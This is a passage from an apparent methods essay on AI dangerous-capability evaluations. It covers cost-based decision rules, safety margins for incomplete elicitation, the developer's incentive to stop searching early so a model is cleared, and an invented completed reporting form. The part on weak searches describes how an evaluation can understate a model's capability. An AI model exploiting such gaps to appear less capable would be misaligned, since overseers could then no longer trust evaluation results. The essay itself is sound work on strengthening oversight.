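The exact calculation gives 29%. Both are well above the 10% break-even probability for a cost ratio of 9 to 1, so the developer should act even though the score is below the threshold. In units of C_false, the expected cost is 0.72 for acting and 2.52 for not acting. The decision would change only if a missed trigger were less than about 2.6 times as costly as a spurious one.

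The prior also affects the decision. Suppose the same winner had scored 46% on 50 search tasks, and the evaluator knows from earlier work that true rates average 30% with a spread of 5 points. Combining this prior with both scores lowers P to about 13%. The developer should still act at 9 to 1, but no longer at 5 to 1. A report should state the prior and, ideally, show the result under a second one.

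These probabilities concern only the winner. If the evaluator believes a better configuration would add 5 points, the relevant probability is about 81%, the chance that the winner's true rate is at least 35%. An assumption about unsearched configurations can therefore affect the decision more than the choice of prior does.

Smaller tests cause more spurious triggers under this rule. At 9 to 1, a developer can forgo safeguards only if the winner solves at most 15 of 50 tasks, or 71 of 200. A configuration with a true rate of 30% would trigger safeguards 43% of the time with 50 tasks, but only about 4% with 200. A developer that wants to avoid needless safeguards therefore has a reason to pay for a larger test. In the example, certainty about the winner's true rate would be worth 0.72 × C_false, so the developer should be willing to spend up to that amount on further testing. It may need to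 keep safeguards in place in the meantime.

The hardest part is estimating the costs. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that thresholds for misuse should start from expected harm. Its proposed minimum threshold for cyber risk has important uncertainties, and its analysis of biological risk still lacks expert estimates of how much AI would help at each stage of an attack. Evaluators can avoid false precision by showing the decision for a range of cost ratios, as the kidney study does with seven ratios chosen in advance. The rule also treats all missed triggers as equally harmful, although missing a true rate of 80% would probably do more harm than missing one of 41%.

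### Choosing and defending a margin

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires companies that sign it to include an "appropriate" safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable, but it gives no number. The margin must account for insufficient elicitation, among other uncertainties, and the company must describe it in its report to the EU's AI Office.

An evaluator can estimate part of the margin from the search. If true rates have a spread of 5 points, the best of 40 configurations is on average 1.5 points better than the best of 20, and the best of 1,000 is about 7 points better than the best of 20. The margin therefore depends on how much longer an attacker would search. The evaluator also has to add the loss from picking the wrong configuration among those already tried, which in this example is about 3.6 points with 50 search tasks.

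Evaluators can estimate the margin less theoretically from experience with earlier models. After an earlier model's evaluation, a second team can continue the search and measure, on fresh tasks, how much it improves on the first team's winner. Izbicki and colleagues describe a comparable method for setting margins in science, in which researchers choose the smallest margin that would have given the right answer in earlier studies. They warn that a few studies may understate random variation. An evaluator with only two or three earlier models should likewise widen the margin to allow for this variation.

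The evaluator can plot the score against the token budget. A flat curve suggests that more tokens would add little, at least with the same scaffold. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the margin has to cover the further increase expected at larger budgets. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that performance in two simulated attacks rose by a roughly constant amount each time the budget was multiplied by the same factor, with no plateau. The evaluator then has to decide what budget an attacker could afford and extrapolate to it.

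None of these methods can rule out a rare configuration that works far better than the rest. If a fraction q of all configurations is exceptional, a random search that tries K configurations misses all the exceptional ones with probability (1 − q)^K. After 20 unsuccessful tries, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that fewer than 14% of configurations are exceptional. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 unsuccessful tries. A skilled search may do better than a random one, but nobody can prove how much better. Evaluators should therefore report which kinds of configuration the search left out, such as fine-tuning, so that readers don't assume the margin covers them.

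Leaving out the margin amounts to setting it at zero, which assumes that the search found the best configuration. That is usually the least plausible choice, although any particular margin can fairly be called arbitrary. Evaluators can therefore report the largest margin at which their conclusion still holds. If the winning configuration solves 56 of 200 held-out tasks, the upper bound on its success rate is about 34%, so the model stays below a 40% threshold as long as unsearched configurations add less than about 6 points. Readers can then judge whether a 6-point improvement is likely.

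More seriously, an evaluator could pick the margin after seeing the score. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends settling capability thresholds while designing an evaluation rather than debating them while it is under way. The margin and the cost ratio should be settled at the design stage too. Both go out of date as scaffolds improve. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects the thresholds themselves to change with regular reassessment, so a decision of "not crossed" should have an expiry date.

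### The incentive to stop searching early

A developer that wants to avoid a trigger benefits from a weak search, because the same model is then more likely to be cleared. In the example with a spread of 5 points, the true rate averages 30% for a single configuration and about 36% for the winner of a 20-configuration search. With 200 held-out tasks and no margin, the three-outcome rule clears a 30% configuration 90% of the time and a 36% configuration only about a third of the time.

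A margin that shrinks as the search grows can remove this advantage, but a fixed margin of 5 points does not. If attackers could search all 1,000 configurations and find the best, the right margin is 16.2 points after the evaluator tries one configuration and 10.5 points after 20. Adding each margin to the corresponding average true rate gives 46.2%, the model's attainable capability. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the spread from earlier searches, because it can't be estimated from a single configuration.

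Minimum requirements also help. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* requires evaluators to be at least as good at elicitation as the people who might misuse the model. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a larger budget still lets a model solve harder tasks. Neither would prevent a developer from searching half-heartedly among poor prompts, so an outside team should sometimes try to beat the highest score the developer reported.

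If a developer can carry on as before after an inconclusive result, it has a reason to run small tests, because these rarely show that a threshold has been crossed. Under the cost rule, however, a small test makes safeguards more likely, because it leaves a higher probability that the true rate is above the threshold.

### A completed reporting form

The form below describes an invented evaluation using the numbers from the worked example. It builds on the records that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to keep. Those records also include the company serving the model and whether its safeguards were on. The margin and the cost ratio are illustrative, not recommendations.

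| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim under test | The model solves at least 40% of tasks of this kind in a single attempt |
| Search space | Prompts, three scaffolds and two sets of tools, with the model's safeguards off; no fine-tuning |
| Configurations tried | 20, all in the attached log, including failures |
| Budget | 1,000 search runs, with up to 10 million tokens per run |
| Selection rule | Highest score on the 50 search tasks, as registered before the search |
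| Search score | 23 of 50 (46%), for the record only |
| Held-out score | 76 of 200 (38%), with one run per task |
| Interval | 32% to 44%, with a 5% chance of error on each side |
| Correction for selection | None, because the held-out tasks played no part in the search |
| Margin | 5 points, as registered before the held-out test; a second team gained 3 and 4 points on the two previous models |
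| Result under the three-outcome rule | Undecided: the lower bound is below 40%, and the upper bound plus the margin is 49% |
| Probability of being at or above 40% | 28% for the winner under a flat prior; 81% if a better configuration would add 5 points |
| Cost ratio | 9 to 1, so safeguards apply above a probability of 10%; for the winner alone, the decision changes below about 2.6 to 1 |
| Decision | Apply the stronger safeguards now, and test the same configuration on new tasks |
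| Expiry | Six months, or earlier if a clearly better scaffold appears |
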